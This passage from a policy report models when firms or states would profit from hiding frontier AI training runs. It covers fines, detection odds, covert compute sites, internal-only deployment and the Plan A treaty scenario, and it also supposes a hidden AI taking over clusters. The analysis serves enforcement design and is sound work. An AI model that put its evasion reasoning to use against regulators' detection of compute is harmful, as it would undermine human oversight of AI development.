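If a developer paid a modest fine of $20 million, the environmental pattern suggests that lost reputation would add almost nothing, while the two studies of financial misconduct suggest it would add another $150 million to $180 million (own calculation). That is more than the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A developer that only failed to notify a regulator should expect a loss near the low end, while one that misled investors and customers for years could lose much more. No study has measured the share price of a company that authorities caught hiding a training run, so this comparison depends on how similar the cases are.

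If a treaty prohibited large training runs, customers and staff might see breaking it as far more serious than missing a filing deadline, because the public would regard the run itself as dangerous. The law might also require chip makers, lenders and cloud companies to cut off the developer. That would increase the total loss, but most of it would be a legal penalty rather than damage to the developer's reputation.

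### What managers risk personally

Managers who decide to hide a training run may lose more than shareholders if it comes to light. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) follows 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for financial misrepresentation. By the end of the enforcement process, 93 percent had lost their jobs. Of the 2,206, 28 percent faced criminal charges, with prison sentences averaging 4.3 years.

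These managers had mostly deceived investors, which is itself a crime. Under the AI Act, a manager who only failed to notify the European Commission would not face prison, and the company would pay the fine. Managers face serious personal risk when hiding the run also requires smuggled chips, false accounts or lies to federal investigators. A large run on small nodes is more likely to involve such crimes than a small run at one site, because the developer has to buy more hardware and hide more spending.

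## When evasion stops paying for a firm

Hiding a training run makes financial sense for a firm only if the gain exceeds the extra cost of secrecy plus the expected penalty. Under today's reporting laws the gain is small, because the firm can train the same model openly and hiding the run would save it little more than paperwork. If a law banned or delayed the run, the gain from hiding it would be a large part of the model's value. In the illustrative case below, a firm facing such a law could pay almost three times the ordinary cost of the run and still break even.

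### Crime as an economic choice

The economist Gary Becker devised the standard model of this kind of decision in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. Offenders in this model have the same motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery and murder.

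Suppose an offense brings in an income Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum f. Then

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the offense is worth Y − pf, the income minus the expected penalty.

A firm deciding whether to hide a training run has to subtract the cost of secrecy as well. Let C be the cost of a declared run, k the cost premium, G the gain from evading, p the probability of detection and L the loss if an authority finds out. The firm evades if

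G > (k − 1) × C + p × L

Solving for k gives the break-even premium, above which evasion no longer pays:

break-even premium = 1 + (G − p × L) ÷ C

G is what the firm would gain over its best lawful option if secrecy cost nothing and nobody found out. The lawful option may be doing the same run openly, doing a smaller run or waiting for permission. If the law bans the run, C is what the run would have cost before the ban. L covers fines, seized hardware, lost sales and lost trust.

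Suppose the declared cost is $100 million, the gain from evasion is $400 million, the loss if caught is $900 million and the chance of detection is 25 percent. The expected penalty is $225 million, which leaves $175 million to spend on secrecy, so the break-even premium is 2.75x. If the loss is only a $1 million fine, the break-even premium is about 5x. If the loss is $900 million but the chance of detection is 45 percent, the expected penalty is $405 million and the break-even premium is 0.95x, so evasion loses money even if secrecy costs nothing.

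The table varies the loss and the chance of detection in this example (own calculations).

| Loss if discovered | 10% chance | 25% chance | 45% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5.0x | 5.0x | 5.0x |
| $100 million | 4.9x | 4.75x | 4.55x |
| $900 million | 4.1x | 2.75x | 0.95x |
| $3 billion | 2.0x | Below 1x | Below 1x |

Better detection barely changes the break-even premium when the fine is small, but when a firm stands to lose $900 million, each additional percentage point in the chance of detection lowers that premium by 0.09x.

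In Becker's formula, the offender keeps the income even after a conviction. But an authority that finds a hidden model may be able to take it off the market, and the firm then loses the gain as well. If the $900 million doesn't already include that loss, the firm keeps the $400 million only 75 percent of the time, and the break-even premium falls from 2.75x to 1.75x (own calculation).

### How much a hidden run has to earn

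$100 million buys the computing for a run of nearly 10^26 FLOP. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same figure for the cost of a frontier run, though it dates from 2024 and the largest runs now cost several times as much. The firm could afford one off-grid site at 2.75x, even with chips bought at a markup, but not small nodes at 64x.

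The break-even premium varies from run to run because it depends on the size of the gain relative to the cost of computing. The next table instead shows the smallest gain that makes each design worthwhile, using the middle premiums and the 25 percent chance of losing $900 million (own calculations).

| Covert run | Premium | Extra cost of secrecy | Smallest gain with expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
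| 10^25 FLOP, one site | 1.16x | $2 million | $227 million |
| 10^25 FLOP, small nodes | 6.7x | $63 million | $288 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, one site | 1.16x | $18 million | $243 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, small nodes | 64x | $6.9 billion | $7.2 billion |

In three of the four cases, the expected penalty is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of secrecy. At 10^25 FLOP, even a premium of 6.7x amounts to $63 million, a small expense for a large technology company. The premium is the deciding obstacle only for the largest run on small nodes. The table assumes the same chance of detection for every design, which understates it for networks of small nodes.

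### Reporting laws and bans

Under a law that only requires reporting, a firm that hides a training run saves only the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $5 million for a $100 million run, hiding saves money only if the hidden run costs less than 1.05 times as much as an open one, even with no penalty for evasion. The cheapest hidden site costs 1.16 times as much, so a firm would lose money by building one just to avoid reporting.

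The firm could still train in its ordinary data center and keep quiet. Secrecy then costs nothing, and the firm saves money if the expected penalty is less than $5 million. California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation wouldn't deter it, even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, so a 1 percent chance of the full fine, an expected penalty of $6 million, would be enough to deter it (own calculations).

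*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyzes a similar choice for a company handling personal data. The company saves 100 million rupees a year by ignoring the rules, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. It should comply if the combined chance of a breach and a sanction exceeds 2.9 percent. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. That conclusion fits large companies under the AI Act, but in California the main weakness is the size of the fine.

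A ban or a long wait for a permit makes the gain from hiding a run much larger. If a model would earn a profit of $2 billion a year and the permit takes three months, hiding the run could be worth up to $500 million. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even premium is then 3.75x (own calculation). Rahman considers the added cost of dispersed training "economically unpalatable" at present, but thinks developers may accept it if regulation becomes a bottleneck. The formula supports both parts of that view for runs near 10^25 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP on small nodes, even a severe bottleneck would justify the cost only for a firm that expected to gain billions.

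### Selling a model that nobody can explain

The leading developers earn so much that $400 million is a modest gain. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August at more than $40 billion, about three times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion by the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic takes in $400 million in less than two days (own calculation). Revenue isn't profit, but a hidden model would only have to add slightly to such a business to cover its training cost.

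Those companies make money by selling access to their models, which is harder when a model's origin has to stay secret. Business customers want to know what they are buying, and the more capable the model is, the more people will ask how the firm trained it. Under a treaty that banned large training runs, offering the model for sale could expose the run.

In the example, the firm has to keep at least $225 million of the $400 million gain, or 56 percent, to cover the expected penalty. If its gain falls to $200 million because it can sell to only half its usual customers, evasion doesn't pay at any premium (own calculation).

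Investors are another obstacle. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether companies would release models that can do AI research. In ten interviews, financial pressure came up as a reason to release them. One start-up founder said the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue, so "holding a model back is expensive". The interviews were about lawful models, but a firm hiding an unlawful one would have the same problem. It also couldn't show the model to investors, even in confidence, without giving them something they could report.

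Insurance deters evasion less than it may seem to, because lawful developers also have trouble getting it. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Its insurance also didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to EconoFact, OpenAI couldn't buy as much coverage for new AI risks as its potential lawsuits might require, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

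Insurance cover may shrink further. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts that insurers will exclude some or all uses of AI when policies next come up for renewal. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave it unclear whether they cover still others. A developer that trains in secret loses only the cover it could have bought by training openly, which may not be much.

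### Using the model inside the company

A firm can also profit from a model without releasing it. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In ten interviews, participants mentioned the scarcity of computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to speed up its own research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries.

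At that rate, $45 million of computing would replace $450 million in salaries, a net saving of about $400 million (own calculation). But the rate is one person's guess. More cautiously, if a company pays 1,000 researchers $500,000 each and a hidden model makes them 20 percent more productive, the extra work is worth $100 million a year. Reaching $400 million would take four years, by which time ordinary models would probably have overtaken the hidden one. Salaries understate the value, however, if faster research gives the company a lead over its rivals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that in a winner-takes-all market, companies may have no incentive to release a highly capable model until they have a "champion".

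A hidden model could also help improve declared ones. Companies already train large models in order to transfer some of their abilities to smaller, cheaper ones, a process called distillation. One of Field and colleagues' participants expected developers to do this with models they never release. The firm would then earn its money from a product that looks lawful, recovering much of the commercial value lost to secrecy.

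Internal use also produces fewer clues. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside a company attracts none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny by researchers and competitors that a released model does. They also find gaps in the law. SB 53 covers internal use but doesn't define how "extensively" a company must use a model, and it gives the state no independent way to check what the company reports. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act could not be enforced against a model that never leaves the company.

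Secret internal use is therefore a bigger problem for regulators than secret sales, because it is harder to detect and the gain could be large. Its main weakness is that the people who use the model know about it. A model that speeds up the work of 1,000 researchers has at least 1,000 potential witnesses. The firm can reduce that number by restricting access, but it then gives up part of the gain.

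### Firms that can't pay

A firm with less than $900 million in assets can't lose $900 million, so the threat of that loss deters it less. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. "Judgment proof" is the legal term for people and firms that can't pay what a court orders. In the break-even formula, L can't be larger than the firm's assets. If the firm in the example has only $200 million, its expected penalty falls from $225 million to $50 million, and its break-even premium rises from 2.75x to 4.5x (own calculation).

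Shavell also found that people and firms with few assets have a stronger reason to be careful under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, they pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, and they take too little care. Under a negligence rule, they pay nothing if they take enough care, so being careful frees them from liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely.

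A reporting duty resembles the negligence rule, since a firm that files its documents avoids the fine. If a firm would save $5 million by not filing and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, a large enough fine can deter it as long as it has $50 million in assets. A ban on a valuable model is much harder to enforce with fines. If a firm would gain $400 million by breaking the ban, has a 25 percent chance of being caught, and secrecy costs it nothing, no fine can deter it unless it has at least $1.6 billion to lose (own calculations).

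For start-ups under the AI Act, the €15 million cap on fines limits losses before bankruptcy does. Bankruptcy matters more when the loss includes damages for an accident, which are not capped. The owners may also have more at stake than the start-up's bank balance, because an unlawful training run could destroy a company whose value lies mostly in its prospects.

Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for related parties such as parent companies, and criminal penalties. Insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Otherwise it can make them less careful, because someone else pays for the accident. An insurer that doesn't know about a hidden run can't charge for it, so compulsory insurance would do little against secret training. A minimum level of assets would guarantee that developers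 have something to lose, but Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it may undesirably exclude some small firms. Liability for parent companies and investors seems more promising here, since they have money at stake and some control over what the developer does.

### Who takes the risk

A firm's decisions involve shareholders and executives, who face different risks. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, and most large investors own many other companies, so they may care mainly about the average outcome. An executive risks a career and possibly prison. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the offender's lost earnings to the value the offender places on lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence costs a highly paid person more.

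Attitudes to risk also determine whether a severe penalty or a likely one deters more. Suppose an executive with $10 million would receive another $4 million for approving a hidden run. A 25 percent chance of losing $12 million and a 50 percent chance of losing $6 million both have an expected cost of $3 million, leaving an average profit of $1 million. With logarithmic utility, a common way to represent dislike of risk, the executive refuses the first gamble and accepts the second (own calculation). Severity therefore deters risk-averse people more than likelihood does. Becker showed that the opposite holds for people who like risk, and that only the expected penalty matters to people who are indifferent to it.

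Early studies of seven serious crimes, cited by Becker, found that the probability of conviction usually had a greater effect on crime than the punishment did. In his model, this means the offenders liked risk. Findings about burglars and car thieves may not apply well to AI executives, although start-up founders have also chosen an unusually risky career. A founder whose company will fail without a better AI model has little to lose, and might hide a training run that a salaried manager would refuse to approve.

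The formula also assumes that the firm knows the probability of detection. Nobody does, since no authority has publicly caught a firm hiding a large training run. People also misjudge small probabilities. They often give too much weight to an unlikely event when someone describes it to them, but sometimes treat a very unlikely one as impossible.

It is risky to rely on enormous fines that authorities rarely impose. A 1 percent chance of losing $22.5 billion has the same expected cost as a 25 percent chance of losing $900 million. But if executives treat 1 percent as zero, the larger fine has no effect on them, and if they treat it as 5 percent, they perceive an expected loss of more than $1.1 billion (own calculations). Few developers could pay $22.5 billion anyway.

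The chance of detection also grows with time. At 2 percent a month, it reaches 6 percent over a three-month run and 38 percent over a two-year run. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even premium falls from about 4.5x for the short run to 1.5x for the long one (own calculation). Rahman expects this to push evaders toward shorter runs, although those cost more. The risk continues after training because the firm still has to use the model.

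### Pressure from competitors

A firm's gain from evasion depends on what its rivals do. If a rival trains a better model in secret, a firm that obeys the law loses customers. Suppose this makes obeying the law worth $300 million less. The gain from evading then rises from $400 million to $700 million, and the break-even premium rises from 2.75x to 5.75x. But the rival's model would also make the firm's own hidden model less valuable. If the hidden model's value falls by $200 million, the gain is $500 million and the break-even premium is 3.75x, still well above 2.75x (own calculations).

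*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a related choice, in which two profit-maximizing firms continuously decide how fast to develop AI. Once the leader's technology passes the safe point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the firms are level, both pause if they are only slightly past that point but race if they are far past it. The model doesn't include hidden development, but it suggests that restraint can sometimes serve a firm's own interest, which reduces the enforcement a rule needs. This stops being true once development has gone far enough.

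*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they lagged behind their opponent, and that they responded to the opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk alone couldn't explain their behaviour. An experiment with a simple game can't predict how often companies would break the law, but it suggests that the firm most tempted to hide a training run may be a struggling competitor that believes, rightly or wrongly, that others are already cheating.

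## When evasion stops paying for a state

A government can use the same condition as a firm to decide whether a hidden training run is worthwhile, but almost every term in it changes. The government wouldn't fine itself, can supply its own land and electricity, can compel its staff to keep quiet and doesn't need to sell the model. But it risks sanctions, sabotage, retaliation and the loss of an agreement that may be protecting it. These stakes are so much larger than the cost of computing that a state could accept extra costs for secrecy that would ruin most firms. How many chips it can hide, and for how long, limits it far more than money does.

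### The condition, term by term

A firm evades if its gain exceeds the extra cost of secrecy plus the expected penalty. For a state, the gain and the penalty each have several parts:

q × V > (k − 1) × C + p × (S + R + A)

Here q is the chance that the hidden project succeeds in time to matter, and V is the value of success. S is the cost of sanctions, R is the damage from sabotage or retaliation, and A is the value of the agreement, which the other side may abandon if it discovers the breach. As before, k is the cost premium, C is the cost of the same project done openly, and p is the chance of discovery.

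The cost of secrecy, (k − 1) × C, is small for a large state. In the scenario discussed below, a hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e, which would cost about $16 billion at the earlier price of $31,000 each. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the hardware for an open American national project at around $230 billion a year. Paying double for the hidden chips would add another $16 billion, or about 7 percent of that annual figure (own calculations). Subsidized land and power still have a cost, since the electricity could have supplied a factory, but no minister has to justify the expense to a lender.

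A state can also jail people who talk, so it needs to spend less than a firm does to keep them quiet. People may still defect, though, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as a highly feasible way to look for secret projects.

The value of the agreement is much harder to estimate. Suppose a state values the agreement at $1 trillion and a decisive lead in AI at $5 trillion. The project would cost $20 billion if done openly. If done in secret, it has a 10 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of discovery, which would end the agreement. The expected gain is $500 billion and the expected loss is $600 billion, so cheating doesn't pay even if secrecy adds nothing to the cost. The table shows our own calculations with invented values, changing one assumption at a time.

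| Change to the example | Expected gain | Expected loss | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 billion | $600 billion | Below 1x |
| Chance of discovery is 40% | $500 billion | $400 billion | 6x |
| Chance of success is 20% | $1,000 billion | $600 billion | 21x |
| Agreement has an even chance of collapsing anyway | $500 billion | $300 billion | 11x |
| Sanctions and retaliation cost another $1 trillion | $500 billion | $1,200 billion | Below 1x |

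Nobody can measure the trillions assumed here, but fairly small changes in the odds would move a state from never cheating to cheating at almost any price. Raising the premium from 2x to 4x would add $40 billion to the expected cost of cheating, while raising the chance of discovery by ten percentage points would add $100 billion.

The people who decide may also weigh the losses differently from the country as a whole. A commenter on the scenario objected that an agreement could make Chinese citizens richer and still reduce the power of the leaders who have to sign it. Leaders may likewise give less weight to sanctions, since most of the cost falls on people who had no say in the project.

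### Hidden chips are the scarce resource

A state that runs short of hidden chips can't easily get more, whereas it could raise money through taxes. Once an agreement puts chip factories under joint control, any more chips it buys must be ones that someone has failed to register. Its stock also shrinks as servers fail. If 2 percent of servers failed each month, as at IBM, and the state could neither repair nor replace them, only 30 percent would still work after five years and 9 percent after ten (own calculation). A state with its own engineers would do better, but would still have to strip some machines for parts to keep others running.

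The size of the facilities a state can hide also limits its total hidden compute. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a state actively conceals its facilities, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). A project using 500,000 H100e would need at least five such sites, even if each held 100,000.

Power is less of an obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would draw about 650 megawatts. But performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so chips four years newer than the H100 would do the same work on about 100 megawatts (own calculation), which is as much as the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce.

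A government might conceivably make up the shortage with ordinary computers, but it couldn't do so secretly. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world.

### The estimates for *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed public estimates of a state's hidden capacity come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree around 2030 to hold back improvements in AI software. They keep building data centers under mutual monitoring and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that governments will take it. The scenario's supplement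 on covert projects estimates how much computing China could divert before such a deal began.

The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent (80 percent interval) of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its policies competently. Other accounts of the modeling give somewhat different figures. The table converts them all using the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 (own calculations).

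| Figure | Share of world capacity | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median cited by a reader | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Alexander's summary | 1.5% | 3 million |

The reader's median does not account for detection, which may explain why the scenario uses a smaller number. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the interval, so it is better read as a bad case than as the expected one.

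The scenario's 500,000 H100e is a little less than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Those smuggled chips were about 3 percent of the world's capacity at the time. In the scenario, the world has so many more chips by 2029 that a similar number makes up a quarter of one percent of capacity.

In 90 days, the hidden project could still complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the size of Grok 4. But if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 in 2025, they would reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2029, two hundred times the size of the hidden run (own calculations).

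Alexander estimates that the hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. A reader who worked through the Chinese branch of the scenario inferred that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044.

In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the scenario, the scenario's team estimates that the secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing capacity the leading labs had before the deal. The team gives the project about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040, and puts the chance that the deal will dissolve or badly degrade by then at about 50 percent.

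### The premium in years

For a state, the more useful measure of the premium is lost progress, or how many years the hidden project needs to achieve what an open one would in a year. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, reports the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times as much computing makes the final surge in AI progress about five times faster. The table applies the rule in reverse, to projects with less computing (own calculations).

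| Hidden capacity, compared with a leading lab before the deal | Time to make one year of the lab's progress |
|---|---|
| One third | 2 years |
| One tenth | 5 years |
| One thirtieth | 11 years |
| One hundredth | 25 years |

The same reader assumed that an unrestrained lab was about a year from superintelligence when the deal began. On that assumption, a project with a thirtieth of the lab's capacity would need about 11 years. That agrees with Alexander's "north of a decade", but both figures depend on the same group's modeling, so one can't confirm the other. The rule also describes a period when AI does most of the research, and it may not hold for a small project that still relies on people.

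The top of the estimated range for hidden capacity, 1.4 percent, is fourteen times the bottom, so a project at the bottom would take about six times as long as one at the top (own calculation). A state that diverted a few times as much capacity as expected could cut the wait from a decade to a few years.

The parts of the cost premium also differ in how much they slow a state down. Power, buildings and guards add expense but little delay. Training overhead, the extra hardware a dispersed run needs, uses computing capacity the state can't replace. For 10^25 FLOP on small nodes, the earlier middle value of about 4x would lengthen the wait from 11 years to 29. At the 38x overhead for 10^26 FLOP, the wait would be well over a century (own calculations). A state with a fixed stock of hidden chips therefore has a strong reason to keep them in a few large sites, even though those are easier to find.

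*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement is stable only if each country could still respond in time if the other secretly pulled ahead. The time available to respond shrinks as computing capacity grows. In the paper's example, a follower that is six months behind and has as much computing as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

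If an authority has a 5 percent chance of discovering the project each month, its overall chance is 46 percent over 12 months but only 20 percent over 4.4 months. It would need a monthly chance of about 13 percent to reach 46 percent in 4.4 months (own calculations). A project with a thirtieth of a leading lab's capacity would take much longer than 4.4 months, which gives its rivals many more chances to find it.

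### What could make the hidden project faster

Algorithms are the main weakness in the argument that a small project must be slow. Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so the hidden project would receive nearly everything the declared ones discover. One reader asked why a project with that help would need ten years to do one year's work. The AI Futures Project answered that computing power is a key driver of progress, and that the plan deliberately scales computing instead of algorithms because ideas, unlike chips, can leak. Some methods would also help a small project less because they work only at a very large scale or depend on specialized hardware.

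Davidson instead prefers to start by freezing hardware and improving software slowly. He concedes that software progress is likely to leak to covert projects. To counter this, he suggests stricter information security and algorithms that run badly on their hardware.

Better methods could also reduce the computing that dangerous AI requires. A thirtyfold improvement in efficiency would let the hidden project do what the leading labs could do before the deal. Some readers think a single discovery could achieve much more. One pointed out that, by a common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak of one H100, so a project with 1.5 million H100e would have the raw power of more than a million brains. The team replied that such leaps seem rare, since people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That history is reasonable evidence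 that a leap is unlikely in any given year, but weaker evidence for a whole decade in which AI systems help with the research.

Intuitions about covert projects differed when the scenario was written, and the question remains very uncertain. According to the scenario, such projects would be much more worrying if the deal began later, after AI had started to automate its own development, because a state would then hide more capable AI systems along with its chips.

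Even if the modeling is right, it may measure the wrong kind of success. The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project with less than a 10 percent chance of victory "would not be worth taking in the first place". But in the example above, a 10 percent chance would be enough to justify cheating if discovery is only 40 percent likely.

A reader raised a different objection, that China gains whenever the agreement slows America down, whatever happens to the hidden project. That is a reason to sign the agreement, but it doesn't by itself justify cheating, which puts the same gain at risk. A stronger reason to cheat is insurance, since a state that sees a 50 percent chance of the deal failing may want hidden chips in reserve. But under Plan A, declared capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a few hundred thousand old chips would make hardly any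 difference in the race that followed the deal's failure.

### When all declared training stops

A small hidden project matters much more if nobody else is training. Plan A allows declared AI to keep improving, so the hidden project has to catch up with it as it advances. The AI Futures Project also describes a full shutdown, Plan S, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty comes close to one. Under such an agreement, the hidden project only has to catch up with AI that has stopped improving.

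In that case, 100,000 hidden H100e could complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 300 times the draft treaty's limit (own calculation). The AI Futures Project accepted that a project of this size would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring more under Plan S. It imagined negotiations dragging on until 2040 while the hidden researchers made their algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and came within a few years of automating AI research.

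A commenter who favors dismantling the chip industry disagreed. He thought governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would be too afraid of AI to attempt a secret project. He put the chance that espionage would uncover a hidden project at over 70 percent, and expected bombing to follow. He also believed that most of the chips would break after about five years. Because the world would have given up robots, drones and large clusters, he argued, there would be few for a hidden AI to take over, and its owner would have to build them where others could see them. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secretly developed AI might help a state seize and use a few percent of the enormous declared clusters.

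Another participant replied that fear only changes where states set the limit, and that each country could still gain an advantage by going slightly beyond it, however low it was. This seems right about the incentive, but the commenter's better arguments concern the expected loss from being caught, which is very large if a state faces a 70 percent chance of discovery followed by an air strike. His estimate is only a guess, but a full shutdown would make intelligence findings easier to interpret, since any large group of AI chips in operation would be suspicious.

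The draft treaty's limits on efficiency research would also cut off the steady supply of free ideas that a hidden project would get under Plan A, so the project would have to rely on its own scientists.

### Sanctions and retaliation

The threat of retaliation deters a state only if it believes its rival would notice the breach and act on it. Plan A relies on what it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Under this arrangement, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada, within America's reach. The chips also stop working unless they receive regular encrypted messages from the other country. If either state catches the other cheating, it can destroy the cheater's declared computing within hours.

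Davidson doubts that a government would punish a breach by destroying the violator's data centers. A country that did so would expect to lose its own next. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike would therefore protect the cheat. By 2040, an attack would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild the data centers, and those would make up most of the physical economy.

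A state that punishes another could end up further behind it. In the plan, China has 20 percent of the world's computing in 2040 and the United States 35 percent. If both lost their data centers and fell back on the chips they had in storage, China's computing would drop from about half of the United States' to about a tenth. An attack on declared data centers would also leave a hidden project untouched until someone found it.

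A breach may also be hard to recognize. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence for a dangerous AI project may be disputed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares that evidence to a verdict from a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing. Governments might also refuse to sign an agreement for fear that a rival would use its power to destroy data centers against them in an unrelated quarrel.

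According to the same critique, China might not want the deal. The American lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else, and may expect to catch up without help. A state that sees little value in an agreement has little to lose by breaking it. The AI Futures Project replies that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but it means the deal's value to each side changes with the race. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

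Arms control treaties have a mixed record of lasting. As Alexander notes, the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The threat of ending an agreement deters evasion less when a state thinks the agreement is likely to end anyway.

### Iraq's calutrons and Iran's Fordow plant

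Secret uranium enrichment is the closest historical parallel, because states have spent both money and time on it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb. One of its main tools was the calutron, a machine that separates uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and then abandoned them as too expensive. Iraq chose them anyway, partly because the designs were public and it could make many of the parts at home. It accepted an inefficient process to stay secret, much as a developer does by training on small nodes.

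Iraq's whole nuclear program cost billions of dollars, by some estimates as much as $10 billion. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, Iraq had only a few of its planned production calutrons running and had not made enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Foreign intelligence agencies had not recognized the calutron program, and inspectors uncovered it only after the war. The extra cost didn't deter Iraq, but the calutrons' inefficiency delayed the program long enough for an unrelated war to end it.

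Iran secretly built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, roughly 6 percent of the 50,000 or so planned for the country's declared plant at Natanz. The American, British and French leaders revealed the site in September 2009, days after Iran had acknowledged it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and more than two years before enrichment began there.

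Sanctions over Iran's nuclear program as a whole then became much tighter. In 2015, the US Treasury estimated that they had cost the country more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012, ten times the price of the 500,000 chips in the Plan A scenario (own calculation). Iran kept enriching uranium through the worst of the sanctions and agreed to limits only in 2013 and 2015. The United States bombed Fordow in June 2025, nearly sixteen years after the site was exposed. A state considering cheating could conclude that discovery is costly, but that military retaliation may take a long time.

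The comparison between secret uranium enrichment and secret AI training fails in two ways. A bomb needs a fixed amount of enriched uranium, which keeps almost indefinitely, so even a slow plant can eventually produce enough. A lead in AI depends on what rivals have, so a slow project may fall further behind every year. AI chips also have many lawful uses, while a hall of centrifuges has very few, so finding chips is weaker evidence of a secret program.

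Destroying the equipment also achieves less in AI than in uranium enrichment. Bombing an enrichment plant stops its production, but a state can copy a finished AI model to another site before an attack. The historical record includes only the secret programs that somebody eventually found. Under a full shutdown, a hidden AI project is more like a uranium program, because it then has to reach a fixed level of ability and can keep working toward it for as long as its chips last.

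## How stricter enforcement changes the calculation

An authority can deter covert training by making secrecy more expensive, catching more evaders, punishing them more heavily, or making open declaration cheaper or more rewarding.

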